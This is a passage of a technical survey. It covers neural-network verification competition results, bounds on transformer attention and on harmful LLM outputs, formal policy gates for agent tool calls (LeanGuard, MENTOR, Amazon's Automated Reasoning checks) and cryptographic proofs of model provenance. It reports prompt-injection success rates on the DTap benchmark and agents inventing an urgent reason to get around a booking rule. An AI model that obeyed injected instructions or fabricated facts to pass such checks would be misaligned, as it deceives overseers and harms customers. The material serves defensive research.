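| Bright | 1,026 | 1,022 | 2,048 | 0 |
| NNV | 1,028 | 963 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 878 | 898 | 1,776 | 1 |
| n2v | 632 | 1,045 | 1,677 | 0 |
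| ACT | 799 | 759 | 1,558 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 14 |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 0 | 254 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN won again and solved 94% of the problems. The last column needs some care. It combines false proofs with answers of "violated" that lacked a valid counterexample, and these are very different failures. A wrong "violated" wastes an engineer's time, while a wrong "holds" can put an unsafe network into use. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples. NeuralSAT made 86 of its 94 errors on one set of 1,080 problems, where it solved 963 and still finished with a negative score.

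Some answers counted under "correctly" in the table may be wrong, because for most problems nobody knows the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, the organisers accept "violated" if the tool supplies a valid counterexample, so a tool that wrongly answers "holds" usually loses points only if another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and can answer "holds" if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. The competition credited 204 of them, which are probably right, though SobolBox did not prove them.

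Two sets of problems were designed to expose such mistakes. The first consists of encoded SAT formulas whose answers the organisers know. All 14 of SuperSimple's errors and CORA's only error were on these formulas. The second, SoundnessBench, includes counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. α,β-CROWN made its only error on this set, which its own team had proposed.

Vibecheck, the runner-up, was written largely by AI. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It scored 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344 and gave no incorrect answers on 3,373 problems. That is an impressive test result, but it doesn't prove that the program is sound, and proofs were supposed to provide better evidence than tests. All the code in a verifier of this kind belongs to the trusted base, whoever wrote it.

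With certificates, most of the code would no longer have to be trusted. For the claim about ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the certificate would list the split at x = 0 and, for each half, the inequalities that contradict one another. On the right half, the negated claim gives y > 1, the active unit gives y = x, and the region gives x ≤ 1, so 1 would have to be less than 1. A checker only has to confirm that the two halves cover the region and do the arithmetic. Several research groups have worked on verifiers that produce such proofs. Ladner and colleagues list requiring them as a longer-term goal, so for now the competition accepts "holds" without a proof.

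### What the tools proved

The largest network in the main track was VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its 18 problems allowed changes to anywhere from one pixel to all 150,528 numbers in the image. α,β-CROWN proved all 18, and three other tools proved 15 or 16. A decade ago, a network with 300 ReLUs was a serious challenge for verifiers.

Size is a poor guide to difficulty, however. The same track included two vision transformers, which are image networks with the architecture used in language models. They had only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and the permitted change was one step of 1/255 per colour value. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 problems. (Its team, which proposed the set, had removed those that a basic version of its method could already prove.)

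Another tool, ACT, returned "holds" for all 200 problems. The team had removed the problems for which an attack found a counterexample, so a program that always returned "holds" might have scored just as well, though ACT's result may instead reflect a much better method. ACT made ten errors elsewhere in the competition.

Developers can make proofs easier by training a network to be verifiable, but this usually makes it less accurate. One set of problems used image classifiers trained in this way. With changes of up to 2/255 per colour value, one of them classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove 66.0% to be both correct and robust. For changes of up to 8/255, the corresponding figures for the same design were 57.2% and 35.5%. Both accuracies, 83.5% and 57.2%, are far below what ordinary training achieves on these images.

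The method looks most useful for small controllers, which have few inputs and precise requirements. Two tools solved all 80 problems about the stability of a controller for a simulated drone. Another set of problems concerns whether a safety property holds across the controller's entire range of states, which is a much stronger claim than robustness around one example. However, the proof represented the drone's physics with a small neural network trained to imitate them. The result is therefore a theorem about this world model, and someone still has to show that the model matches the drone.

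### Why attention is harder

A transformer represents its input as a sequence of tokens, which in a language model are words or fragments of words. Its attention layers combine information across tokens. Each layer computes three lists of numbers for every token, called the query, key and value. It then scores each token against every token it may attend to, by taking the dot product of the first token's query and the second's key. The softmax function turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer outputs the weighted average of the values. Because the query and key both change with the input, and each weight depends on all of the token's scores, splitting ReLUs doesn't reduce attention to linear cases.

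In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) attributes the difficulty of certifying attention to the product of query and key. If the query is fixed, a computer can find the exact worst case efficiently. If the query also varies and each token can move within a box, the problem is NP-hard even with two tokens.

Verifiers therefore enclose the product between flat planes. Suppose a query number q and a key number k both lie between 0 and 1. The planes "q" and "k" are both valid upper limits on the product qk. Where q is 1 and k is 0, the product is 0, but the first plane allows 1. An earlier method always used the same plane. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine both by writing the smaller of q and k as q − ReLU(q − k), which lets them reuse the methods for choosing lines around a ReLU.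 They obtained more precise bounds on most of the 1,400 robustness problems they tried, which covered ten models that classify the sentiment of a text, including the compact language model TinyBERT.

The softmax is more tractable. Suppose a verifier has only a range for each token's score and must find the lowest possible weighted average of the tokens' values. It should raise the scores of tokens with low values and lower the scores of tokens with high values, but it isn't obvious what to do with those in the middle. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) proves that a single cutoff always gives the minimum. After sorting the tokens by value, the verifier sets the score of every token below the cutoff to its maximum and the score of every token above it to its minimum. With 49 tokens, it tries 50 cutoffs instead of 2⁴⁹ combinations. The paper also proves that no sound method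 can get a tighter bound from the score ranges alone.

Better softmax bounds helped a lot on an easy task. For a small attention model that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they raised the share of correctly classified images that the verifier could certify from 20.3% to 77.8%, for changes of up to 3% of the brightness scale. With all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. Something other than the softmax bounds makes the ten-digit proofs fail, and the bounds on the products are probably part of the reason.

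Ataei's method bounds the scores and the values together. An earlier method, α-CROWN, uses the adjustable slopes without branching. Ataei's bounds were tighter than α-CROWN's on all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, typically by a factor of four to twenty. (A head is one of the parallel attention units in a layer.) Halving the permitted change cuts the error of the bound to roughly a quarter, so for small changes an engineer can tell whether a head is fragile or the bound is loose. But each result concerns one head, and a proof about the whole model would have to follow the effects through all twelve layers.

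Tools such as PyRAT and CORA instead use an abstract domain, a family of shapes that enclose all the values a network can produce. A common choice is the zonotope, which writes each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. For example, a number x between 0 and 1 becomes 0.5 + 0.5e, where e is one of these unknowns. x − x is then exactly 0, which plain ranges cannot show. The competition report also cites ZonoGPT, a 2026 proposal by the NeuralSAT team for an abstract domain for large GPT models.

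### Language models that generate text

Proofs about generated text are harder still because a language model chooses one token at a time, usually at random. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out that a verifier limited to querying the model must, in the worst case, try every input in the set. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token inputs. They translate a single-layer transformer into a simpler machine that approximates it and has a finite number of states, for which checking methods already exist.

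Another approach is to fix the starting text and examine only its likely continuations. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, build a tree in which each branch adds one of the most probable next tokens, and they merge all the others into a single "rest" branch. A program called a model checker then computes exact probabilities over the tree, such as the chance that the text becomes biased, as measured by a count of gendered words. They applied the method to several language models, including versions of Llama and Gemma.

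The results are exact for the tree, but the tree may leave out much of what the model could write. If the branches cover 90% of the probability at each step, ten steps may cover only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Even if the tree contained no bias, up to 65% of outputs could still be biased, because the analysis does not cover outputs outside the tree.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use a similar tree to show that harmful answers to a given prompt are possible. The search starts with the continuations judged most likely to be harmful, based on the model's internal activity, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. The sum cannot exceed the true probability of harm, however badly the search goes, so it is a sound lower bound. For Phi-4 and two Llama models, the method found positive bounds, some around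 one in a million, where ordinary sampling with the same amount of computation found no harmful answers. The bounds depend on a separate classifier of harm, which in several experiments was only a short list of words.

A safety case requires an upper bound on the probability of harm, and sampling gives only modest assurance. By the standard formula that Nazeri and colleagues use for comparison, 1,000 harmless answers in a row to one prompt show with 95% confidence that the probability of harm for that prompt is below about 0.4%. A model that answered the prompt a million times could still produce several thousand harmful answers within that bound.

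### How far robustness is from honesty

Local robustness means that small changes to an input don't change the decision, whether or not the decision is right. A classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust, and a language model that gave the same false answer to every rewording of a question would be robust too. In text, it is also unclear which inputs should count as close, since adding the word "not" is a small change that should often reverse the answer.

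The competition's closest problems to a test of honesty are in a set called safeNLP. Some involve chatbots that should admit to being machines when a user asks, and others involve harmful medical advice. For each example sentence, the designers generated paraphrases and used a language model to convert every version into a list of 30 numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. They then drew the smallest box containing all these points. The tools must check whether a small classifier gives the right label to every point in the box. The leading tools settled all 1,080 problems. The classifier labeled every point correctly in 418 of them and mislabeled at least one point in the other 662.

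A successful proof shows that the classifier will recognise a question about whether the chatbot is human, for any wording whose 30 numbers fall inside the box. The classifier has about 4,000 parameters, and the proof doesn't cover the much larger model that produced the numbers, wordings that fall outside the box, or the chatbot's answer. To prove that the answer is honest, someone would first have to define, in terms of the chatbot's own numbers, what the chatbot takes to be true and what it is asserting. None of the properties in the competition includes such definitions.

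## Checking an agent's actions against a formal policy

A precise rule about an agent's actions is much easier to write than a precise definition of honesty. A language model may be far too large to prove anything useful about, but a tool call that issues a refund contains little more than an order number and an amount. A program can check these against a rule in a fraction of a second. Supporters of this approach therefore leave the model unverified and use a policy gate to check each action as the model attempts it. The guarantee doesn't cover the model's reasoning or intentions, but it holds for any model, including one that an attacker has steered.

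### How a gate handles a refund

A typical gate works in five steps:

1. The software that runs the agent intercepts the tool call before it reaches the tool.
2. The gate looks up the facts that the rules mention in trusted records, such as the shop's payment database. It does not take them from the model.
3. It evaluates the rules on the call and these facts.
4. It allows the call, in which case the tool runs, or denies it.
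5. After a denial, it returns a reason that the agent can act on.

Suppose a customer used a coupon on an order listed at 100 dollars and paid 80. The shop's rule is that a refund may be at most the amount paid. The agent requests a refund of 100, perhaps because the order page shows that total. The gate now has three statements:

- paid = 80 (from the payment record)
- refund = 100 (from the tool call)
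- refund ≤ paid (the rule)

The three statements cannot all be true, so the gate denies the call and returns the reason. The agent can then try again with 80. If the agent had supplied the amount paid in its call, it could have written 100, either by mistake or because of an instruction hidden in the customer's message. The statements would then have been consistent, and the refund would have gone through.

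A second language model could make the same decision, but less reliably. *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (2026) tried six models as dedicated checkers. On average they let through 18% of unauthorised requests, with a range of 2% to 48%, and one checker also rejected 40% of legitimate requests. The checkers accepted near misses three to five times as often as clearly different values, and a refund of 100 when 80 is due is arguably a near miss. A program that compares the values returns the same result whichever model runs the agent.

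### Checking the policy itself

Now suppose the engineer mistakenly wrote the rule as "at most the listed total". A refund of 90 passes, although the customer paid only 80. The gate has applied the rule correctly, so checking calls more carefully will not reveal the problem.

An SMT solver can find it before the gate goes into use. The engineer leaves the amounts open and asks whether any values satisfy all of the following:

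- refund ≤ listed (the rule as written)
- paid ≤ listed (coupons only lower the price)
- refund > paid (the outcome the shop wants to prevent)

The solver returns an example, such as listed = 100, paid = 80 and refund = 90. If the engineer corrects the first line to "refund ≤ paid", that line contradicts the third, and the solver reports that the formula is unsatisfiable. This proves that the rule doesn't allow an excessive refund on any order, whereas the gate checks one call at a time. However, the engineer had to state the unwanted outcome separately, and someone who confuses the listed and paid prices in the rule could make the same mistake there.

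Some checks on a policy don't need such a statement. *VEPA* (2026), a system that updates an agent's rules from feedback, tests whether two rules with opposite decisions can apply to the same event. Amazon's gate for agents, AgentCore Policy, uses rules written in a language called Cedar. *Prove It, Part 2* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026) describes how the gate checks for policies that allow or deny everything, and for rules that have no effect. The faulty refund rule would probably pass all of these checks, because it allows some refunds, denies others and conflicts with no other rule. Tools such as *NOMOS* (2026) generate the rules from a written policy, which adds translation errors to any the engineer makes.

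### LeanGuard

The most thoroughly verified gate of this kind is LeanGuard, which Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built in Lean 4, a language for writing programs and proving theorems about them. A LeanGuard policy contains three kinds of rule. A permit marks a class of actions as authorised, and the gate denies any action that has no permit. A requirement adds a condition, for example that the customer owns the order. A forbid blocks an action outright. The gate allows a call if and only if

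(at least one permit holds) and (every requirement holds) and (no forbid holds) and (no error occurred).

The last condition covers missing evidence. Suppose the payment record is unavailable and a rule reads "not (refund > paid)". A poorly written program might evaluate the comparison as false because "paid" has no value, and the rule would then hold. LeanGuard treats the missing value as an error and denies the call.

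Rules can also refer to past actions, such as requiring that the agent looked up an order before changing it, or that it exchanges each order at most once. LeanGuard records an allowed call before the tool runs, so an agent that receives no reply cannot simply resend the same payment. A customer's confirmation counts once, for the exact action the customer saw.

The soundness theorem states that if LeanGuard allows a call, the call and its history satisfy the policy. It uses a definition of the policy's meaning that is written in temporal logic (a logic for statements about sequences of events) and is separate from the code that evaluates the rules. Lean checks the proof when it builds the policy, so individual calls need no new proof. The theorem removes most of the gate's decision logic from the trusted base, which still includes the records, the software that reads them and the rules themselves.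 The guarantee also assumes that every consequential call goes through the gate.

Sankar and colleagues first tested LeanGuard on τ²-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a telecom company. A model drafted the rules from the benchmark's written policies, and people corrected them. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks. Without a gate, the models made at least 33 calls that broke the formal policy and changed a record, in 28 of 1,390 episodes, and with LeanGuard they made none.

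The zero follows from the design, since the gate runs only the calls it allows, so the change in task success is more informative. Success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the gate gave no reasons for its denials, and to 70.9% when it gave reasons, though the second drop could be due to chance. The drop was largest on retail tasks, from 73.9% to 66.0% even with reasons. Agents given reasons also met the missing requirement and got the action through more often, 48 times compared with 34.

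Lean can also search for a permitted call close to the one it denied. The search found a repair and proved it was permitted for 88 of the 252 denials caused by a wrong value in the call, typically in about two milliseconds. In 64 of these, the repair sent a refund to the original payment method. Sankar and colleagues ran the search afterwards on recorded episodes, so it isn't known how much the repairs would have helped the agents.

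The other benchmark, DTap, includes direct attacks, where the malicious instruction is in the request to the agent, and indirect attacks, where it is in material the agent reads.

| Result on DTap | No gate | LeanGuard with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Legitimate tasks completed, all domains | 53.1% | 12.5% |
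| Legitimate tasks completed, telecom only | 75.1% | 75.3% |

The fall from 53.1% to 12.5% occurred because the agents in this test had permission to read records but not to change them. The gate therefore blocked bookings, trades and emails whether an attacker or a customer had asked for them, and the agents completed no legitimate tasks in travel, finance or law. About half of the lost tasks were medical ones that failed because the gate blocked patient registration. Telecom tasks rarely require changing a record, so the gate did not reduce the completion of legitimate tasks there, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

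The low attack rates therefore partly reflect how little the agents could do. On τ²-bench the agents could change records, but nobody attacked them. Neither benchmark tests whether a gate can allow useful changes during an attack, which is the case most businesses would care about.

LeanGuard allowed no call that changed a record in any of the 289 attacks that still succeeded on DTap. The harm was in text the agent wrote, which a gate on tool calls does not examine. Examples include a false bill amount, a manipulated diagnosis, and a request for a customer's card details under a false pretext.

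On τ²-bench, Sankar and colleagues also had a language model judge whether each episode broke the original written policy. It flagged 9.7% of episodes without a gate and 6.5% (88 episodes) with LeanGuard and reasons. LeanGuard had allowed every call in those 88 episodes, and an audit found both mistakes by the judge and gaps in the formal policy. The judge flagged 18 correct roaming activations because it didn't have access to the record showing that the phone was abroad. In other episodes, agents broke rules that the formal policy had left out, such as the limit on how much data a customer may add.

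A few flagged episodes involved faulty confirmations. In the experiment, a separate model stood in for the customer's confirmation screen and generated approvals from the dialogue. At least one approval omitted the customer's limit on the payment. The soundness theorem still held in that episode because a matching approval was on record, and the error was in the trusted base.

### MENTOR and the duty to finish

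An agent can comply with a list of prohibitions by doing nothing, and a gate that can only deny calls may leave an agent repeating the same blocked request. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with a gate that also tracks what the agent still has to do.

MENTOR's running example is a company's travel manual. The agent must check the distance before it books anything, must not book flights for trips under 500 km, and may book business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is available. It must also eventually book the trip. MENTOR expresses the rules about the order of actions in temporal logic and converts them into a graph of a game in which the agent chooses a call and the environment determines the result. For each position, a program works out which calls would make compliance impossible, immediately or later, and which would bring the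 task closer to completion. The agent cannot declare the task finished while a duty remains unfulfilled, unless it reaches a preset limit on the number of calls.

The SMT solver Z3 handles the rules about values. Suppose the agent tries to book a business-class flight from Toronto to Chicago. The distance check has returned 700 km, so a flight is allowed, but the request gave no urgent reason. MENTOR blocks the call, and Z3 finds that economy class would satisfy the rule. In the refund example, the same kind of search would show that the agent may refund up to 80.

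Anand and colleagues measured the share of tasks that an agent completed correctly in all five attempts. On airline tasks, MENTOR raised this share from 34% to 61% for GPT-5.4 mini. On retail tasks, it raised Claude Haiku 4.5's share only from 23% to 26%. Weak models gained the most. On a set of banking tasks, Llama 3.1 went from 0% to 76%, while the stronger Qwen3.6 went from 82% to 90%.

MENTOR gets some of its facts from a language model, the labeler, which converts the user's request and any tool results from plain text into values such as "urgent = false". Anand and colleagues observed agents inventing an urgent reason so that they could book business class. MENTOR prevents this because the labeler reads the original request instead of the agent's claim. But if the labeler misreads the request, Z3 will apply the rules correctly to a false fact. Language models also write MENTOR's formal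 rules, in a loop that compares the rules with example cases. Agreement with the examples is evidence that the rules are right, but doesn't guarantee it.

### When the facts are uncertain

A policy may depend on facts that are on record, such as whether a customer paid 80 dollars, and on facts that a classifier often has to guess, such as whether a file contains personal data. Most gates cannot use a guess directly. For example, the gate in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses rules in Datalog, a language for deriving facts from other facts, where each fact is either true or false.

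The obvious solution, a cut-off, discards information. Suppose a classifier gives one message a 45% chance of containing company secrets and another a 25% chance. With a 50% cut-off, the gate lets the agent send both to an outside service, even though the chance that at least one contains secrets could be as high as 70%.

In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) use probabilities to compute an upper limit on the chance that an agent's actions violate the policy. In their example, an agent redacts file A, combines the redacted version with file B, and emails the result to a supplier. File A has a 90% chance of being sensitive, file B has a 20% chance, and the redaction tool fails 10% of the time.

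If these events are independent, the chance that sensitive data survives redaction is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The chance that the email contains sensitive data from either file is then

0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 0.272.

But the events may not be independent. The tool might fail only on sensitive files, which would raise 0.09 to 0.1. Those failures might also happen only when file B is harmless, so the two risks would never overlap and would add up to 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A company that blocks emails with a risk of 30% or more would then block this email, although it would allow it if it assumed the events were independent.

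The gap can be much larger when an agent runs the same redaction tool twice, because the second run will probably miss whatever the first one missed. A verifier that shares its system's blind spots has the same problem.

Finding the exact worst case means considering every combination of facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each new fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore track only the probabilities of single facts and of pairs. This drops some of the constraints on the worst case, but they prove that doing so can raise the computed maximum and never lower it, so any error can only make the system block too much.

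In tests on recorded agent runs, with risk limits of 20%, 50% and 80%, the method blocked every run whose exact worst-case risk was over the limit. At least 98% of the runs it blocked were over the limit. On command-line tasks, a calculation that used the same probabilities but assumed independence missed between 4% and 17% of the runs over the limit. The method took about a quarter of a second per run on average. The probabilities in these tests were randomly generated, and the method was judged against the exact worst case, which restricted the tests to short runs. The results show that the approximation is close, but not how many real leaks it would prevent.

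The method has two serious limits. First, it adds worst-case risks together. If an agent combines 20 files that each have a 5% chance of being sensitive, the upper limit reaches 100% and the gate blocks the email, although the risk would be 64% if the files were independent. Second, it assumes that attackers cannot change the error rates, but attacks that do so are a major reason for having a gate. An engineer can estimate a tool's failure rate from trials, but the estimate is of little use if an attacker can word a document so that the classifier misses it.

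### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

AgentCore Policy, Amazon's gate for agents, denies any action that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action always overrides one that permits it. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks instead test whether a chatbot's written answer follows from a company's policy, which covers part of what a gate on tool calls does not check.

Before deployment, language models convert the policy document into variables and logical rules, which people can review. When the chatbot answers a question, several language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. If their translations disagree, the verdict is "ambiguous". Otherwise, an SMT solver looks for a case in which the policy and premises are true but the conclusion is false. If there is none, the verdict is "valid". If the conclusion can never be true when the policy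 and premises are, the verdict is "invalid". If the conclusion could be true or false, the answer depends on something it doesn't mention, and the verdict is "satisfiable".

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues), Amazon's research paper on the system, gives an example where solving clearly helps. A senior citizen with 35.40 dollars asks whether this is enough to enter a park in the low season. A chatbot says no, but the solver found that using 15 credits brings the total to 35.34. Without credits, a 40% discount reduces the low-season price from 37.50 to 22.50, and a 10-dollar fee and 10% tax bring the total to 35.75. Credits cost 60 cents per dollar of admission, but they look like a bad deal because using them limits the discount to 25%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, acting as judges, both accepted the chatbot's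 answer.

Amazon advertises the checks with a figure of 99%. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), an announcement from the company's cloud division, claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the figure. A reader might take this to mean that the system recognises 99% of correct responses. The research paper reports something very different. Its main test produced 1,689 decisions, 1,131 on correct answers and 558 on incorrect or unanswerable ones:

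| What the figure measures | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that were not false approvals | 1,679 of 1,689 | 99.4% |
| "Valid" verdicts that were right | 169 of 179 | 94.4% |
| Correct answers that the system recognised as valid | 169 of 1,131 | 14.9% |

An and colleagues call the first of these figures soundness. They acknowledge that their measure, like ordinary soundness, rewards abstention. The system is not sound in the usual logical sense, since it accepted ten false claims. Buliani and colleagues write in their article for start-ups that more than 99% of "valid" verdicts were correct, but the paper's figure is 94.4%.

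The fairest comparison is with a panel of three language-model judges that had to agree. Translation and solving made Amazon's system stricter than the panel. It made 10 false approvals to the panel's 30, but recognised only 14.9% of correct answers, compared with the panel's 32.4%.

Independent evidence is limited. The test data is not public, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026), a paper from outside Amazon, reports similar figures of over 99% soundness and 15.6% recall (the share of correct answers recognised), but it appears to summarise Amazon's own results.

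Several hours of human review of the formal version of an airline's refund policy raised the share of correct statements recognised from 25% to 45.5% and reduced false approvals from two to zero. But the test included only 18 incorrect statements, so the true false-approval rate could still be as high as about 15%.

Amazon defends the low coverage by saying that a rejected answer can go to a human or back to the chatbot for revision. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of "valid" answers from 9% to 46%. But repeated revision also gives the chatbot more chances to find a wrong answer that passes. An and colleagues allowed up to ten rounds on 14 questions that the source documents do not answer. Amazon's system approved one answer, while four methods that used language models as judges each approved between 9 and 14. The sample is tiny, but it supports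 the argument that a stricter verifier approves fewer wrong answers from a system that keeps trying to pass.

*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) points out that in systems of this kind, the translation remains part of the trusted base. The checks return findings but do not block anything themselves, and the company's own software decides how to respond. AWS's product documentation, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, adds that a "valid" verdict covers only what the policy's variables can express. Its example is a student who claims the right to submit homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether the note is genuine, the system may find the claim valid.

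## Proving which model produced an output

A policy gate works with any model, but safety evaluation results apply only to the model that was tested. If the provider can later serve a different model, the evaluation gives the public little protection. Users of an online service see only text, and *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) notes that a provider could save money without their noticing by switching to a smaller model at busy times, storing the weights less precisely, skipping layers, or dropping part of a long conversation.

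The served model can also change by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) recounts that when some companies served the open model Kimi K2, its tool calls were only 61% to 72% similar to those of a reference version. In another case, a bug degraded Anthropic's service for weeks before anyone noticed, and some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters.

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model wrote a particular answer. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists the company's intended uses. Independent evaluators could confirm that the public gets the model they tested, and regulators could require providers to serve only approved models. Proofs could also expose a compromised server, or show that a particular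 model carried out a security analysis.

### The claim

The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights W. One common method uses a hash function, which turns any data into a short value in such a way that nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same result. The provider hashes each block of weights, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one value remains. Changing a single weight changes this value. For an input x and an output y, the provider then proves that

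y = f(W, x),

where f is the published calculation that the network performs. If the model picks its words at random, the random seed is a further input.

This claim concerns only where y came from. If the model with weights W recommends a fatal dose of a medicine, the provider can produce a valid proof for that answer. The commitment also doesn't show whether W is the model that passed an evaluation. Evaluators can establish that only by requiring proofs under the same commitment while they run their tests.

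### Freivalds' check

Most of a network's computation is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. In the 1970s the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a matrix product without repeating the multiplication. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the provider instead returns a matrix C with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51), which has one wrong entry.

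The verifier picks a random list r of zeros and ones. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C were correct, the two would always be equal. Here there are four equally likely choices of r:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error found |
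| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error found |

The check finds the error with probability 1/2, and any other wrong matrix with at least that probability. Twenty independent checks all miss an error less than once in a million. Drawing the entries of r from two billion numbers instead of two reduces the chance that a single check misses an error to about one in two billion.

Multiplying two matrices with 5,000 rows and columns by the ordinary method takes 125 billion individual products, while one check takes 75 million. But the provider must not know r before it returns C. If it knew r would be (1, 0), it could put anything in the second column of C.

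*Maverick* (2026), which shares its name with one of Meta's Llama 4 models, applies this idea directly. The server does the multiplications by the weights, and the client checks them using secret random combinations of the weights. For a Llama 4 model whose weights take up about 400 GB, the client stores only 3.3 GB, and the server does no work beyond running the model. However, someone must first compute the combinations from the weights. Also, only the client can rely on the check, because nobody else can be sure that the random numbers were secret.

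### From one product to a whole network

A customer of a closed model has neither the weights nor the network's intermediate results, so Freivalds' check alone is not enough. Proof systems add several techniques to it.

The provider converts the network's values to whole numbers by scaling and rounding them. With a scale of 256, the weight 0.37 becomes 95. The proof then uses arithmetic in a finite field, which here means keeping only the remainder after dividing each result by a fixed prime p. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses p = 2,130,706,433. Finite-field arithmetic is exact and fast, but 5 and p + 5 have the same remainder, so a cheating prover could pass one off as the other. *Sable* therefore adds limits to every equation to keep both sides below p.

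**The sumcheck protocol.** The bottom-right entry of AB is 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50. We can treat the row (3, 4) as the values of a(t) = 3 + t at t = 0 and t = 1, and the column (6, 8) as the values of b(t) = 6 + 2t. The entry is then a(0)b(0) + a(1)b(1). The check has two steps:

1. The prover claims that the entry is 51 and sends a formula g(t), which is supposed to equal a(t)b(t). The verifier confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 51. The true formula, 18 + 12t + 2t², adds up to 50, so a cheating prover has to send something else, such as 18 + 13t + 2t².
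2. The verifier picks a random t, for example 5. The false formula gives 133. The correct value is a(5)b(5) = 8 × 16 = 128, so the verifier rejects the claim.

Two different formulas of this kind agree for at most two values of t. If the verifier chooses t from about two billion values, a cheating prover succeeds less than once in a billion attempts.

For the last comparison, the verifier needed only a(5) and b(5), not the row or the column. This saves nothing with two terms, but with a million terms, about 20 rounds reduce the sum to one value of a and one value of b. The verifier can also start with a random combination of all the entries, as Freivalds did, so that one sumcheck covers the entire matrix.

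The verifier still needs a reliable source for those two values. If b contains weights, the prover reveals b(5) with a short proof that it matches the commitment. If a contains the output of an earlier layer, a(5) becomes a new claim about that layer, which the prover must also prove. Solberg's proofs work backwards in this way from the model's answer until they reach the prompt, which the verifier already knows.

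Some functions in a network, such as the exponential in softmax, don't reduce to a few additions and multiplications, so designers replace each one with a public **lookup table** of inputs and outputs. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses tables with 65,536 entries. The prover must show that every input-output pair it used appears in the table.

Suppose that the table contains 1, 2 and 4, and that the prover used 2, 2 and 4. (In a real system, each number would stand for an input–output pair.) The verifier picks a random number β, and the prover shows that

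1/(β + 2) + 1/(β + 2) + 1/(β + 4) = 2/(β + 2) + 1/(β + 4).

The left side has a term for every use, and the right side has a term for each table entry used, multiplied by the number of times it was used. If the prover had used 3, the left side would contain 1/(β + 3), and the two sides could be equal for only a few values of β, whatever the counts. Working with remainders also causes a problem here, because p copies of the same term add up to zero. A proof for 16,384 tokens in Solberg's system needs about 700 billion lookups, far more than p, so the system divides them into batches smaller than p.

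**Removing the interaction.** In each of these steps, the verifier chooses random numbers after the prover makes its claim. The Fiat–Shamir method lets anyone check a finished proof later by having the prover compute each random number as a hash of everything it has sent so far. If the prover alters a claim, the random number changes too.

A cheating prover can now make any number of attempts in private, so an error rate of one in a billion is no longer low enough. Solberg draws the random numbers for these steps from a larger field of about 2¹²⁴ elements, which gives an error bound of about 1 in 10³¹ per round.

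The finished proof may still leak information about the weights. FlashProve produces zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal nothing about the weights except that the claim is true, although Anthropic warns that the time taken to produce a proof might reveal some information. Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and closed weights would leak after about 20,000 of them, so Solberg intends the system for open models.

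### What the proofs cost

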